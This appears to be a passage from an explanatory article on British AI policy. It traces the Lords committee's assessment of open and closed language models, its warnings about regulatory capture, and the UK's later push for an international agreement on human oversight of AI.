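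Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, compared AI with the early internet, when open-source software had helped Google compete with Microsoft. He thought that big technology companies now wanted closed systems to avoid being disrupted in turn. He took this view even though his chair is named after DeepMind, which Google owns.

Meta also gave evidence, but the committee made little use of it on this question. The committee quoted Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, on how language models could help people with visual impairments. Microsoft and Google said they generally supported open technology but powerful open models needed more guardrails. Getty Images, which was suing Stability AI over copyright, warned against "gaps in the fabric of regulations" that might exempt open models.

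The committee found merit on both sides. Open models cost less and were easier to examine, but their developers had fewer ways to recall or fix a harmful product. A market of closed models could leave customers dependent on a few suppliers. Britain had about 3,170 AI companies and only 4% of them were large, so the committee thought the country would benefit most from a mix of open and closed models. It asked the government to avoid stifling low-risk open developers and to quickly review the security implications of open release.

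It also predicted that open models would multiply but probably not outclass the best closed ones within three years. The prediction has held with two months left, though the best open models are now only months behind.

### A warning about regulatory capture

Andreessen Horowitz told the committee that the government must not let large AI companies form a "government-protected cartel" because of speculative risks. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also feared that the largest companies would use their wealth to influence regulation. The committee agreed that the danger of regulatory capture was "real and growing".

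The committee's explanation of regulatory capture was more careful than the accusations LeCun and others had made in 2023. In its account, officials who lacked technical knowledge might come to rely on a small group of like-minded industry experts and then write rules that suited those experts' employers, even if nobody lied about AI's dangers. The committee applied the warning to both camps, naming the AI Alliance of Meta and IBM alongside the Frontier Model Forum of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

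Hogarth had invested heavily in AI businesses before his appointment, and the government said he would sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, but it wanted the government to confirm publicly, within six months of such an appointment, that it had dealt with any conflicts of interest. It also recommended that officials measure how new rules affected competition, invite outsiders to challenge their plans and consult publicly on technical standards.

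The committee thought that the government was paying too much attention to extreme risks and that fears of human extinction were exaggerated. On testing, however, it was stricter than Sunak. It wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and called it naïve to rely on voluntary promises from a few companies.

The government's reply disappointed the committee. On 2 May 2024 its chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote to the technology secretary to ask for more action on market competition and copyright, according to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. She called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating".

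### How much the campaign influenced

The campaign deserves little credit for the absence of a British licensing law. Ministers had rejected early legislation seven months before Mozilla published its statement, and Sunak gave his own reasons for keeping to that decision.

The Lords report is better evidence of influence. Brooks had asked for open innovation and competition to become an explicit objective, and the committee recommended making market competition an explicit objective. It left out "open innovation" and added that the objective did not mean backing open models over closed ones. The similar wording suggests that the committee was listening to Stability AI, but the competition regulator had made a detailed case for competition months earlier, so the committee might have made the same recommendation without Brooks.

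Stowell later became a more definite ally. In a Lords debate in November 2024, she urged the government to "avoid policies that limit open source AI development", according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. Labour had promised after winning that year's election to seek legislation on the most powerful models. This gave the campaign its first cause for concern in Britain, but ministers did not turn the promise into a licensing law.

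### Research first, then an international agreement

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests open-weight models and looks for ways to make them safer, but does not license them. It assumes that someone will eventually publish an open-weight model about as capable as the best closed models. This approach is practical because the UK can't stop a Chinese company from posting weights online, but it leaves British companies free to publish dangerous models.

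A parliamentary committee renewed pressure for a law in September 2026 by calling for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

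Independent checks could work for open models if they took place before a developer published the weights. Disclosing incidents would be harder, since developers can't track downloaded copies. There is a good case for an international agreement on both, since most of the best open models come from China and a British law would have little power over their developers. But a British law could start binding companies in Britain without waiting for China or the United States to agree.
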